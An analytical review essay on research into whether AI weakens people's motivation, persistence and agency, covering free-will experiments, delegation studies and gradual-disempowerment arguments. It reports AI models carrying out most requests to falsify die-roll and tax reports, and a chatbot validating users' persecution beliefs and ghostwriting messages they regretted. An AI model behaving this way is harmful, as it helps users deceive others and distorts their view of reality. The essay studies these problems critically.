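The texts used in the experiments make both mistakes easy. In the newspaper article that Schooler and colleagues used, Jerry Coyne writes of New Year's resolutions that "you'll have no choice about whether you keep them". A reader could reasonably take this to mean that trying is useless. When 223 people read either this article or one of two milder ones on neuroscience, the Coyne readers reported the least belief in free will, but their scores for determinism were no higher. Another article, which argued that the soul is an illusion, raised scores for determinism but did not change belief in free will.

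So the most effective text seems to have worked by telling people that they have no choice, without persuading them of determinism. Schooler and colleagues had hoped to test these ideas separately, but they found that belief in free will was harder to shift when they removed or softened some of the challenges in a text. This leaves the runner's case mostly untested.

Seto avoids the problem by using the text that Katzir and Genschow borrowed, which leaves out determinism. In a 2021 study, people who read the low-belief version and described how statements about free will had been false in their own lives felt they had less time left to pursue their goals. In her 2024 experiments, people who did the same thought it less feasible to move up in society.

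These results bear more directly on motivation than the cheating results do, because people who expect little from their efforts may well try less hard. But as in Diel and colleagues' study of mood, the unhappy memories could explain the results on their own. Seto also measured what people expected, not how hard they then tried. Seto's March 2026 overview of the field covers meaning in life, authenticity and goals, but describes no experiment that timed how long people persisted at a difficult task.

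## Five ways AI might weaken motivation or agency

The free-will experiments tested a single idea, that an argument can weaken a belief and that people who hold the belief less firmly then behave differently. Warnings that AI will weaken motivation or agency involve at least five ideas, and a study that supports one of them may be irrelevant to the others.

One way AI might weaken motivation is by changing people's beliefs. They may see what AI can do and conclude that their own effort is pointless, or that their minds are mere machines. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) suggest that when AI has already done the creative part of a job, people may see little point in adding their own ideas. In their Brookings summary of the study, *When people think AI did the creative work*, they add that lost motivation might help explain why AI's productivity gains in experiments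 haven't yet produced large gains across the economy.

The problem might instead be habit. Unaided work may start to feel harder to someone who is used to getting answers on demand. Liu and colleagues found that people gave up sooner after losing an AI assistant, and they argue for a version of this explanation.

AI may also reduce the rewards for extra effort or skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop developing a skill because they expect AI to take it over.

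People may also feel less responsible for work they delegate. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) argue that people find cheating morally easier when they can get a machine to cheat without explicitly telling it to.

The last idea is that people may lose collective power because institutions come to need them less. This is Kulveit and colleagues' main argument, and it would hold even if nobody's motivation or beliefs changed.

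| Route | Exposure | Conduct | Lasting and spreading | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Seeing AI's abilities makes people think their effort is pointless | They try less, even where effort still pays | The conclusion outlives the news that prompted it and carries over to other tasks | People accept that AI outperforms them and try just as hard |
| Habit | Instant answers make unaided work feel harder | People give up sooner without AI | Regular users become less persistent over months | Persistence recovers after a few days without AI |
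| Payoff | AI lowers the reward for a skill, and people notice | They put less into learning or using it | Schools and employers cut back too | Effort holds steady where rewards have clearly fallen |
| Responsibility | Delegating makes people feel less answerable | They request things they wouldn't do themselves | Delegation becomes routine | People are as honest through a machine as in person |
| Collective power | Institutions replace human work with AI | People lose the leverage their work gave them | Competition pushes other institutions to follow | Institutions that hardly need people's work keep serving their interests |

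Belief and payoff are easy to confuse because both can make a person ask "why bother?" A student who gives up Spanish because she expects translation software to make it useless at work may be right, and she may spend the time on something else. If she instead concluded that nothing she learns could ever matter, her problem would be more general, and better pay for Spanish speakers wouldn't solve it.

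Tran, Harper and Price (2026) interviewed 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory programming course for *Why Put in This Much Effort?*. Students questioned whether programming skill would stay useful and whether the hours were well spent, which are doubts about payoff. They also described a confidence that depended on having AI available, which is closer to low self-efficacy. Nearly all said they preferred to learn through effort but felt tempted to use AI as a shortcut. The interviewer had shown each student a one-minute video of AI writing code and then asked how AI affected things such as their enjoyment and confidence, which may have prompted them to think of effects. Without a comparison group, the interviews can't show that AI lowered anyone's effort.

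### Which routes resemble the free-will hypothesis

Only the belief route closely resembles the claim that Vohs and Schooler tested. In both cases, people hear or see something that changes their general view of themselves, and they then behave differently although the task and its rewards haven't changed. The belief route therefore needs the evidence that the free-will research lacked, namely that the message changes people's belief and that the changed belief affects their behavior.

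The habit route doesn't require any opinion about AI. A person could think highly of her own abilities and still find long division tedious after a month of instant answers. On the payoff route, AI changes people's incentives, and they may respond sensibly to the change.

The responsibility route has more in common with the 2008 work, because some psychologists thought that doubting free will gave people an excuse to cheat. But a person who delegates to an AI has an intermediary that can do the cheating for her, and she may use it without changing any of her beliefs.

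Of the five ways, the loss of collective power is the least like the free-will hypothesis. When a bus company buys self-driving buses, a driver may be as motivated as ever, but her union can no longer stop the service by striking.

### Telling people that AI did the work

Very few experiments have tested whether messages about AI's abilities change how hard people try. Nikolova and colleagues ran the closest one, in nationally representative surveys of 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands. Participants learned that many people drink too little water and rated three slogans for a campaign about it. Everyone saw the same slogans, but half the participants thought a marketing professional had written them and the other half thought AI marketing software had. At the end, the researchers measured voluntary effort by inviting participants to suggest a slogan of their own.

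About 26% of people offered a slogan. The share was 3.4 percentage points lower in the group that saw the AI label, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 6 points. The label also made the task feel slightly less meaningful, by about 0.07 standard deviations.

The drop in effort came mainly from the Netherlands, where it was 4.6 points. In the United States it was 0.6 points, with an interval from a drop of 6 to a rise of 5. Brookings describes the effects as similar in both countries, which is fair for meaning but overstates the similarity for effort. The difference between the countries could be due to chance, so the American result doesn't refute the Dutch one. Even if the true effect is 3.4 points, a replication with the same number of people would have only about a two-in-three chance of detecting it.

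It is also unclear whether people held back because they thought AI had made their ideas pointless. Participants rated the slogans as less creative and persuasive when they carried the AI label, and they trusted the software less than they trusted the marketing professional. They are therefore unlikely to have held back because they thought the machine could do better than they could. They may have cared less about the campaign because its organizers hadn't made the effort to hire a writer.

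Lost meaning doesn't explain the result well either. By a new calculation, effort dropped by about 0.08 standard deviations, roughly the same as meaning. As in the free-will meta-analysis, behaviour changed at least as much as its supposed cause, which makes that explanation doubtful.

Two other experiments with AI labels don't fit the belief route. In Abel and Johnson (2025), *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, 654 people read the start of a short story labelled as either human-written or AI-generated. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower but spent as long reading it and were as willing to pay for the ending. Nikolova and colleagues report that, among people who chose to do a one-minute typing task to earn the ending, those who had seen the AI label typed about 19% more words. This is weak evidence that the label increased effort, because different kinds of people may have chosen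 the task under each label.

The other experiment, by Taly Reich and Jacob Teeny, measured confidence. Waikar reports in *Knock Knock, Who's There?* that people who thought AI had written a cartoon caption became more confident that they could write funny ones themselves. Independent judges found the captions from both groups equally funny. Teeny suggests that seeing AI's work may help people get started. So an AI label can apparently raise self-efficacy, perhaps because people don't expect much of a machine's jokes. This effect may change if they come to expect more.

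All of these experiments changed only who people thought had done a piece of work, not whether they thought human effort is generally pointless. The slogan surveys also ended in April 2025, and AI has become much more capable since, so people may react differently to the same label now.

#### News about automation

In two experiments, workers who learned that a machine could do their job became more willing to train, rather than giving up on improving their skills as one might expect. *Automatability of Occupations, Workers' Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train* (Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner, 2023) found that people underestimated how easily technology could automate their occupation. Telling them how automatable it was made them more worried about their future and more willing to take further training. Among people in highly automatable occupations, the share willing to train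 rose by about five percentage points.

*Beliefs about Bots* (2025) describes a similar experiment with German tax advisers. Those who learned about the potential for automation in their field were about five percentage points more likely to plan extra staff training, from a baseline of 76%.

These results count against a simple version of the belief route, in which people hear that machines can do their work and stop trying. But both experiments measured intentions, and people may never take the courses they say they want. Participants also still had reason to hope after getting the information, since retraining can help if automation threatens only some jobs. A message that AI will soon do everything better than people might have the opposite effect.

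#### Study choices

The evidence on what students choose to study is mostly observational. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, an October 2025 survey, 42% of American bachelor's students said AI had led them to think at least a fair amount about changing their major. Among bachelor's and associate degree students combined, 16% said they had changed. Yet Economic Innovation Group's *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI* finds no visible move away from the degrees most exposed to AI, and the share of graduates entering the usual occupations for their degree has changed little. Some students may have moved into exposed fields while others left, or the official figures may lag behind recent decisions.

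Three registered randomised trials could improve on this. Cullen et al. (2026), in *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice*, plan to give people in Denmark one of two messages about AI and may track their later applications and enrolment. *Adapting to AI* describes a trial at a large American state university that will link information about AI's effect on occupations to students' records, with a registered end date of 2036. *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* will measure only the intentions of Chinese school pupils. All three trials are listed as still in development.

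Even a clear result might not show discouragement. A student who switches from accounting to nursing because of AI has responded to a change in payoff, and she may work harder than before. To test for discouragement, the researchers would need to check whether students study less or drop out.

#### Minds as machines

Researchers have hardly tested the other version of the belief route, in which AI makes people think of their own minds as machines. The closest work, *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that when a virtual assistant or robot showed social and emotional abilities, participants credited it with a more humanlike mind, and they then judged real people to be less human and treated them worse. This is a possible harm of humanlike AI, but the studies examined how people treat others, such as employees, rather than whether they give up on their own goals. Nobody seems to have published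 an experiment that made people see their own minds as more machine-like and then measured how long they persisted at a difficult task.

### Delegating to a machine that will cheat

The evidence on responsibility is much stronger, at least for behaviour. Köbis and colleagues published 13 experiments in *Nature*, grouped into four main studies, and preregistered all the experiments with human participants. The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls and, for each roll, earned as many cents as the number they reported. An honest person would earn 35 cents on average, and someone who reported only sixes would earn 60.

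In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to give instructions to a machine in one of three ways:

| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number, such as "if 3, report 3" | about 75% |
| By choosing example data to train the machine | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

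In Study 2, 801 people did the same task, but those offered a machine could decline to use it. About half of them used it, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. People who plan to cheat might be more likely to choose a machine, so Study 2 alone can't show that delegating made anyone less honest, but Study 1 can because its participants had no choice about delegating.

An 80-point gap in a randomised experiment with about 150 people per group is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain how much of the gap reflects dishonesty. Turning a dial part of the way towards profit is more ambiguous than reporting a six after rolling a two, and the person turning it may not think of it as cheating. Köbis and colleagues found that the dial still had an effect when they changed its labels, and that the main results held when they analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting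 people into categories.

AI itself may not be responsible. In Study 3, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than human agents. In Study 4, participants reported earnings subject to a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machines to declare 82.9% of the money and human agents to declare 85.0%, a small but statistically significant difference.

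This is close to evidence against a version of the responsibility route that is specific to AI. An interface that let people ask for profit without spelling out a lie greatly reduced honesty. The experiments didn't let anyone instruct a human through the same interface, so an equally vague request to a person might reduce honesty just as much. But many AI products have similarly vague interfaces, and AI makes delegation easy, so people may use them far more often than they would ask a colleague to cheat.

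Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of instructions to cheat fully, even when refusing cost them money. The AI models carried out about 95% of them in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Köbis and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer models have since replaced. Explicitly forbidding false reports at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' cheating most, while general reminders about honesty did less. This part of the problem doesn't depend on human psychology, because if fewer agents refuse, more cheating happens even when people ask for it no more often.

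The experiments provide little evidence about whether people *felt* less responsible, which is the first step in this route. Köbis and colleagues asked many questions about participants' moral emotions but could not clearly interpret the answers. Free-will researchers eventually found the reverse, a measured change in belief with no reliable change in conduct. The change in conduct that Köbis and colleagues found may be enough for AI product designers to act on, but a claim that AI erodes people's sense of responsibility would need better evidence about what they feel.

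It would also need evidence of lasting effects. After trying the task both ways, 74% of participants in Studies 3 and 4 said they would rather do it themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. This makes it less certain that people would make a habit of delegating dishonest work, at least when the work is this easy.

### When institutions need people less

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument about collective power with an ordinary purchase. A person can buy coffee mainly because other people pay for her work, and farmers, drivers and baristas supply the coffee because they are paid too. The economy serves human wants without anyone having to plan it, because people do the work and spend the wages. Kulveit and colleagues note that labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

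They also argue that governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A state that needs taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work, people lose wages and the power to strike, and the state can fund itself by taxing AI companies. People could still vote and choose what to buy, but those choices would have less influence. A firm that kept people in charge for their own sake would lose to competitors that didn't. Companies enriched by AI could also use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

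This argument rests mainly on claims about incentives, which researchers can examine through wages, tax revenue and how governments have behaved when they didn't need their citizens' labour. It doesn't require people to become lazy, discouraged or confused about free will, so an experiment on persistence could neither confirm nor refute it.

The argument depends heavily on whether AI can replace people across nearly all work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, so workers kept their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues think AI differs because it could also do new tasks that arise. Adoption so far doesn't settle this. Nikolova and colleagues cite a survey in which 43% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs in early 2026, but that use accounted for only 5.2% of work hours.

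Redistribution would solve only part of the problem. Kulveit and colleagues accept that shares or a universal basic income might keep people rich, but people could still lose influence over what the economy does. They call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs.

People might also notice and resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This is a serious gap, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, bans or a change of government long before people lost the means to object. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that the pressures in different areas reinforce one another, so a public that has lost economic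 power has less political power to defend itself. It is hard to predict whether resistance would build faster than people lost power.

The strongest evidence against the argument would be institutions that kept serving people for decades after they no longer needed those people's work. States with large oil revenues are an imperfect test because they can fund themselves with little tax on work but still rely on people as soldiers, officials and police.

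### Signs of lost agency in real conversations

Agency is harder to measure than effort, because researchers have to know what a person wants before they can tell whether she is acting on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of weakened agency in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

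The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are false, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions conflict with those values. They mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, since transcripts rarely reveal all of this. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

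Severe potential to distort someone's view of reality was the most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300). In one pattern, the chatbot repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that family members, colleagues or government agencies were persecuting them. In another, users asked the chatbot for the exact wording of romantic messages, apparently sent them and came back for more.

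The researchers also looked for signs of resulting harm. In 0.048% of conversations, they found evidence that the user had acted on distorted beliefs, and in 0.018%, that the user had acted against their own values. Some users regretted messages the chatbot had written for them and said the words weren't really theirs. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

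But a rare problem is also easy to overcount. If the rating model wrongly labeled one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The 0.076% is best read as a rough estimate of how often such conversations happen.

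About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three problems, compared with about 5% of those about health and under 1% of those about software. So AI may threaten agency most in personal decisions, which experiments with sums and slogans don't cover.

Moderate or severe cases also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why, and the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed. Users rated the moderate or severe cases more favorably than average. This matters for the third link because a company that trains its models to win approval might make the problem worse without intending to.

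The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether people would have fared better without Claude. A friend can also encourage a false suspicion or dictate a text message. The study also didn't follow people from one conversation to the next. It shows that some conversations carry a risk to agency, but not that using AI reduces people's agency overall.

### Delegating more and aiming higher

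An amateur historian spends her evenings transcribing parish registers for a book about her village. She starts using AI to transcribe them and uses the time she saves to begin a history of migration across the county, which she could not have managed alone. She now puts far less effort into transcription, and after a year she has trouble reading old handwriting. If she were tested on a difficult page without AI, she might well give up sooner than she used to.

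She has lost effort and skill at one task, but her agency has probably grown, because she can now carry out a larger project of her own. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They don't count losing a skill as disempowering unless people need it to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values.

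Less effort doesn't always mean less learning. In *Coach not crutch* (2025), people who practised writing with AI put in less effort than those who practised without it, yet improved more on a test the next day. Cutting effort can also be sensible. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, and concluded that the best policy is to automate the cases where AI is confident and leave the uncertain ones to people.

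The historian's case would be worse if AI had suggested the county project and she had gone along without much interest, if she could no longer tell when a transcription was wrong, or if she couldn't finish the book after the company raised its prices. Measuring how long she works at a page would not reveal any of this. Researchers would have to ask what she is trying to do, whether she chose it, and how much of it she could still do if the tool failed.

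AI could also increase her own agency while reducing the power she has as part of a group. If the county archive relies on volunteers like her to transcribe its records, it has a reason to listen when they object to shorter opening hours. Once AI does the transcribing, the archive can ignore their objections, even if their own books have become more ambitious.

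## Giving up sooner after AI help is taken away

Liu and colleagues tested something close to the case of the fictional historian who gives up sooner on a difficult page. In three randomised experiments, people answered questions with an AI assistant, then lost it and faced three more problems alone. The results are the main evidence for the habit route, in which instant answers make unaided work feel harder, so people quit sooner.

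### Three problems alone

In Experiment 1, participants did twelve fraction problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and getting harder. The AI group had a chat window with GPT-5, which had access to the problem on the screen, and the control group had no help. Both groups then did three problems unaided, and skipping one counted as a lack of persistence.

Experiment 2 added three practice problems before anyone had AI. It also gave controls a side panel of worked examples, which disappeared before the test, just as the chat window did. Experiment 3 replaced fractions with reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college-admission test. People answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone.

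| Experiment | Recruits | Test problems skipped: AI / control | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 354 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 | 0.04 to 0.50 |
| 2: fractions | 667 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.27 |
| 3: reading | 201 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.72 |

The first two intervals are new calculations from the published figures. The AI group skipped more in every experiment, but the difference was not significant (*p* = .24) in Experiment 2, by far the largest of the experiments.

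The AI group also solved fewer test problems in all three experiments. In the reading experiment, they solved 76% and the controls 89%. In Experiment 2, Liu and colleagues ran a separate check on people who had got all three practice problems right. Among these, AI users solved 78% of the test problems and controls 85%, a significant difference, while their skip rates were 7% and 5%, which was not. (The counts for this check don't quite add up. Subtracting the exclusions leaves 142 AI users and 145 controls, but the article gives 143 and 140.)

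Skipping explains only part of the lower scores. Dividing problems solved by problems attempted gives 83% for AI users and 90% for controls in the reading experiment, and 84% and 89% in the Experiment 2 check. So people who had used AI also made more mistakes on the problems they tried. The evidence that they performed worse is stronger than the evidence that they gave up.

The reading result also rests on a small number of skipped problems. The 85 people in the AI group had three problems each, so a skip rate of 8% is about twenty skipped problems, compared with between one and four among the controls. Some of these may have been hasty guesses, because Liu and colleagues counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip. When they removed the two AI users with the lowest scores as a check, the group's skip rate fell to 6%, so those two people may have accounted for as much as a quarter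 of the skipping. The difference from the controls was still significant.

### What else could produce the gap

#### Uneven exclusions

In Experiment 1, Liu and colleagues excluded 43 of the 163 controls (26%) but only 6 of the 191 AI users (3%). Random assignment makes two groups comparable only if researchers don't drop different kinds of people from each. If the 43 were mostly people who disliked fractions or couldn't do them, the remaining controls would have skipped fewer problems regardless of how AI affected the other group.

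By a rough calculation, the control group's skip rate would also have been 20% if those 43 people had stayed and skipped about 45% of the test problems. That 45% is four times the rate among the controls who remained, so the exclusions could plausibly explain some of the gap but probably not all of it.

Experiments 2 and 3 avoided the problem by screening people on practice questions that they answered before the AI appeared.

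#### Different instructions

The later experiments introduced a difference in the instructions given to each group. Controls were encouraged to "take your time to work through the solutions" and, in Experiment 2, to use pen and paper. AI users read that they could ask for hints, answers or solutions, but they got no encouragement to be patient. A control who skipped a problem was therefore going against advice she had just read, so the groups might have differed somewhat in persistence even if the AI had never given any help.

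The instructions in Experiment 1 did not urge anyone to take their time, so they can't explain its result in this way, but that experiment had the uneven exclusions.

#### Lost practice

By the time of the test, the controls in the fraction experiments had worked through eleven or twelve problems on their own, while many AI users had mostly read answers. So the AI users may have skipped more problems as much because they had less practice as because they were less willing to try, and the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

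The choice of test problems makes the difficulty worse. The first, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had already appeared during practice in both fraction experiments. The second also required adding 2/3 and 1/4, which had come up in two practice problems. Control participants who had followed the advice to use pen and paper might still have had the answer written down. The reading experiment is better here because every question had new passages, although practice with the format could still have helped.

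#### No reward for trying

Participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so skipping was the quickest way to get paid ($3.40 for about 13 minutes in the reading experiment). This was true of both groups, so it can't have created the gap by itself. But it limits what we can conclude from the gap, because a student in an exam or an employee with a deadline has reasons to continue that the participants lacked.

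#### People who asked for answers

Liu and colleagues found the decline mainly among people who had used AI to get direct answers rather than hints. That fits the habit route, but people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who wants to finish quickly is likely to ask AI for answers and to skip problems after it is taken away.

flyingpenguin's *Skinner's AI*, a critical blog post, points out that these people had done about as well as everyone else on the practice problems in Experiment 2. This makes a difference in basic ability less likely. But three easy fractions reveal little about who will put up with hard ones.

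Liu and colleagues don't mention a preregistration, so readers can't check whether they chose the exclusion rules, the five-second rule or the comparison by type of use before seeing the data.

### The average effect

The averages below are new calculations, not taken from Liu and colleagues. A fixed-effect average assumes that all three experiments measured the same true effect and gives more weight to the more precise ones. By this measure, skipping was 0.20 standard deviations higher after AI use (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.32). Allowing the true effect to differ between experiments raises the average to 0.23 (0.05 to 0.41). Leaving out Experiment 1 because of its exclusions lowers the fixed-effect average to 0.17 (0.03 to 0.32).

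The interval of 0.05 to 0.41 is probably too narrow, because three experiments provide little information about how much the true effect varies. The Hartung–Knapp method, a common adjustment for small numbers of studies, widens it to between −0.16 and 0.62, which includes zero. The average therefore suggests a small effect but does not firmly establish one. In Experiment 2, the gap was about one extra skipped problem for every eleven people.

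The larger experiments found smaller effects, which is the pattern that raised suspicion in the free-will meta-analysis. Three experiments are far too few for the corrections used there, and chance alone would produce differences this large about 15% of the time. Experiment 2 might also have found a smaller effect because it removed the exclusion problem, which would be an innocent explanation for part of the pattern. That doesn't explain why the effect was large again in Experiment 3, which had also fixed the exclusions but used a different task.

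Experiment 2 is not strong evidence against an effect either, because if the true effect is 0.20, an experiment with its precision would produce a significant difference only about two times in three.

### Why people might stop trying

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that when AI finishes a task in seconds, people come to expect it to take less time, and doing it by hand feels harder by comparison. Each request for help could then make unaided work less appealing and the next request more tempting. The other is that people learn what they are capable of by struggling with problems. If they never find out that they can solve hard ones, they have less reason to keep going when they get stuck.

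The experiments did not test either explanation. Testing them would require asking people how long they expected a problem to take, or how well they thought they would do.

flyingpenguin accepts that behaviour changed but disputes what the change means. In the blog's account, the assistant rewarded every request with a correct answer, and the experimenters then cut off the supply. People who are used to a reliable reward often respond badly when it stops, so the test may have measured their reaction to the withdrawal and not any loss of ability. The post is wrong to say that people had no warning, because the instructions told AI users that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems. But its main objection is reasonable. A brief letdown and a lasting loss of persistence would look the same on three problems given immediately after the AI disappears.

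A brief letdown would still matter to someone whose chatbot fails halfway through a piece of work, but it would matter much less for the third link, which requires the change to last. Liu and colleagues call for longer studies in natural settings, but they also warn that the effects of months or years of daily use "may be profound and difficult to reverse". Their experiments provide no evidence about that. They also present the findings as support for the gradual disempowerment argument, which doesn't depend on how persistent people are.

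Some press coverage went further than the study. In *There's yet another study about how bad AI is for our brains*, Engadget reported that ten minutes with AI had made people dependent on it and led to "burnout" once it was taken away. Liu and colleagues measured whether people solved or skipped problems, and did not measure dependence or burnout.

### The nearest thing to a replication

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication that counts how often people skip problems. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It reused the fraction task in a preregistered online experiment with 704 people in five groups. Participants did ten practice problems and then six test problems alone. The relevant comparison is between the 137 people who practised with an ordinary AI assistant and the 146 who practised without one.

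The AI group solved 62% of the test problems and the controls solved 65%. The difference was not significant, but it was in the same direction as the earlier results. By a new calculation, it was about 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.14 to 0.32. That interval excludes a drop as large as the 0.42 in the reading experiment but includes a drop of 0.2, so the study is compatible with a small effect on performance.

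Maier and colleagues suggest that their assistant's design may explain the weaker result. It gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when someone explicitly asked for one. Fewer than 40% of the AI group ever asked for a complete answer. In the earlier research, 61% of the AI users said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. Participants also saw the correct solution after every practice problem, so even those who had relied on the AI had another chance to learn the method.

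This study also offers some evidence on the two proposed explanations. If AI makes unaided work feel harder, the AI group should have rated the test as more demanding. Its rating was only slightly higher, at 7.77 compared with 7.57 on a nine-point scale, and chance could easily produce that gap. If AI leaves people with a poor idea of their own ability, they should be worse at predicting their scores, but Maier and colleagues found no significant differences between conditions in the accuracy of these predictions. People in this study relied on AI lightly, so heavier use might still have either effect.

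Its most useful result comes from feedback that some participants received after each problem, describing how much of the work they had handed over and what that meant for their practice. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer on a given problem and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about half. Because the experimenters assigned the feedback randomly, this is better evidence about the effect of direct answers than a comparison between people who chose to ask for them and people who didn't. But the evidence is still weak. Both results only narrowly passed a one-sided test, and the feedback may have helped by making people think harder about fractions, regardless of what they asked the AI.

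### When correct answers earn money

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, paid participants for correct answers. The task was to arrange six objects in order using five clues. After a first round alone, participants had twenty minutes in which two of the three groups could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object, for a small deduction in points. Everyone then did a final round alone, earning 18 cents for each puzzle solved.

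In the final round, accuracy was almost identical in all three groups. People who had been offered cheap help spent longer on each puzzle rather than giving up sooner. They averaged 112 seconds, compared with 92 for those who had never had AI and 87 for those offered more expensive help. The extra time may not reflect greater persistence, because people who had practised less would also be slower. The speed at which people placed objects correctly did improve somewhat less in the cheap-help group, although the difference was not significant.

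The experiment is a weak test of the habit route for other reasons too. Wu and colleagues analysed data from only 124 people, and 33 of the 82 who could ask for help never did. The help also revealed just one object's position, which left much of the puzzle to solve, whereas GPT-5 could solve a fraction problem outright. Either the pay or the weaker help might explain why people kept working.

People don't always do worse after AI help is taken away. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found that undergraduates who had studied a new topic with AI enjoyed it more and did better than others when tested alone a week later.

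### Days and weeks without AI

Longer studies have mostly measured outcomes other than persistence, such as skill. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a chess-training experiment in which students who could ask for AI help whenever they liked fell behind in skill, and the gap was still there weeks after the training ended. One of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani, says students knew that overusing the help would hurt their learning but used it anyway when a position was difficult. The experiment shows that a difference can outlast a single session, but it doesn't show that the students became less persistent, because a player can get worse at chess and still be just as willing to think about a hard move.

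Giving up is easier to see in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of knowledge workers who went four days without chatbots. One participant abandoned tasks they would normally have given to AI, such as organising information. Others accepted worse results because improving them by hand seemed a waste of time. Web searching, which participants had once found straightforward, now felt cumbersome. This fits the idea that AI changes how hard unaided work feels.

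The workers also had a good reason to put in less effort. Someone who will have her chatbot back on Friday may sensibly leave a tedious job until then, so the delay is weak evidence about her persistence. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from the diaries whether the workers had lost a habit of effort or were planning well. The same problem would affect any experiment in which people know that the AI is coming back.

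*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a much larger and longer withdrawal experiment, which was preregistered. Zhao, Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites, and people who complied for the full two weeks earned an $80 bonus.

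The two-week group did not spend detectably less time working than the one-day group. If losing AI had made people broadly unwilling to work, their hours might have dropped. But hours are a crude measure, because someone can sit at a desk all day and avoid difficult tasks, and many people can't choose how long they work.

The researchers also asked participants how competent and how autonomous they felt. At the end of the two weeks, the groups did not differ significantly on either measure. Two weeks later, when people were free to use AI again, those who had given it up for longer scored about 0.18 standard deviations higher on both. Perhaps managing without AI had shown them what they could do, as the explanation about self-knowledge would predict.

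There are other possible explanations. The two-week group said they were still using AI less at the follow-up, and completing two weeks without AI may itself make people feel capable. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up, and more controls than abstainers had dropped out by the end of the main study. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those who depend on it most.

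Feeling competent is also different from sticking with a difficult task. None of these studies gave people hard problems several days after they had stopped using AI, so they cannot show whether persistence recovers.

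## Interest, effort and learning when people work with AI

Besides giving up sooner, people who work with AI might find their work less interesting, stop improving it earlier or learn less from it. These are different effects, though headlines tend to call them all lost motivation. People who are bored can keep working hard, and some may stop early while still interested in the work because they have nothing left to gain by continuing.

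### Boredom on the next task

In *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 people. (A different team ran the object-ordering puzzles.) Participants did office tasks such as drafting an email, writing a Facebook post or reviewing a subordinate's performance. Some used ChatGPT for the first task and then did a different task alone, while others did both alone.

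People produced better work with AI, such as performance reviews that were longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when they moved on to the solo task, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20% on average, according to the team's summary, *Research: Gen AI Makes People More Productive—and Less Motivated* (American Association for Physician Leadership). Both measures stayed about the same for people who worked alone throughout.

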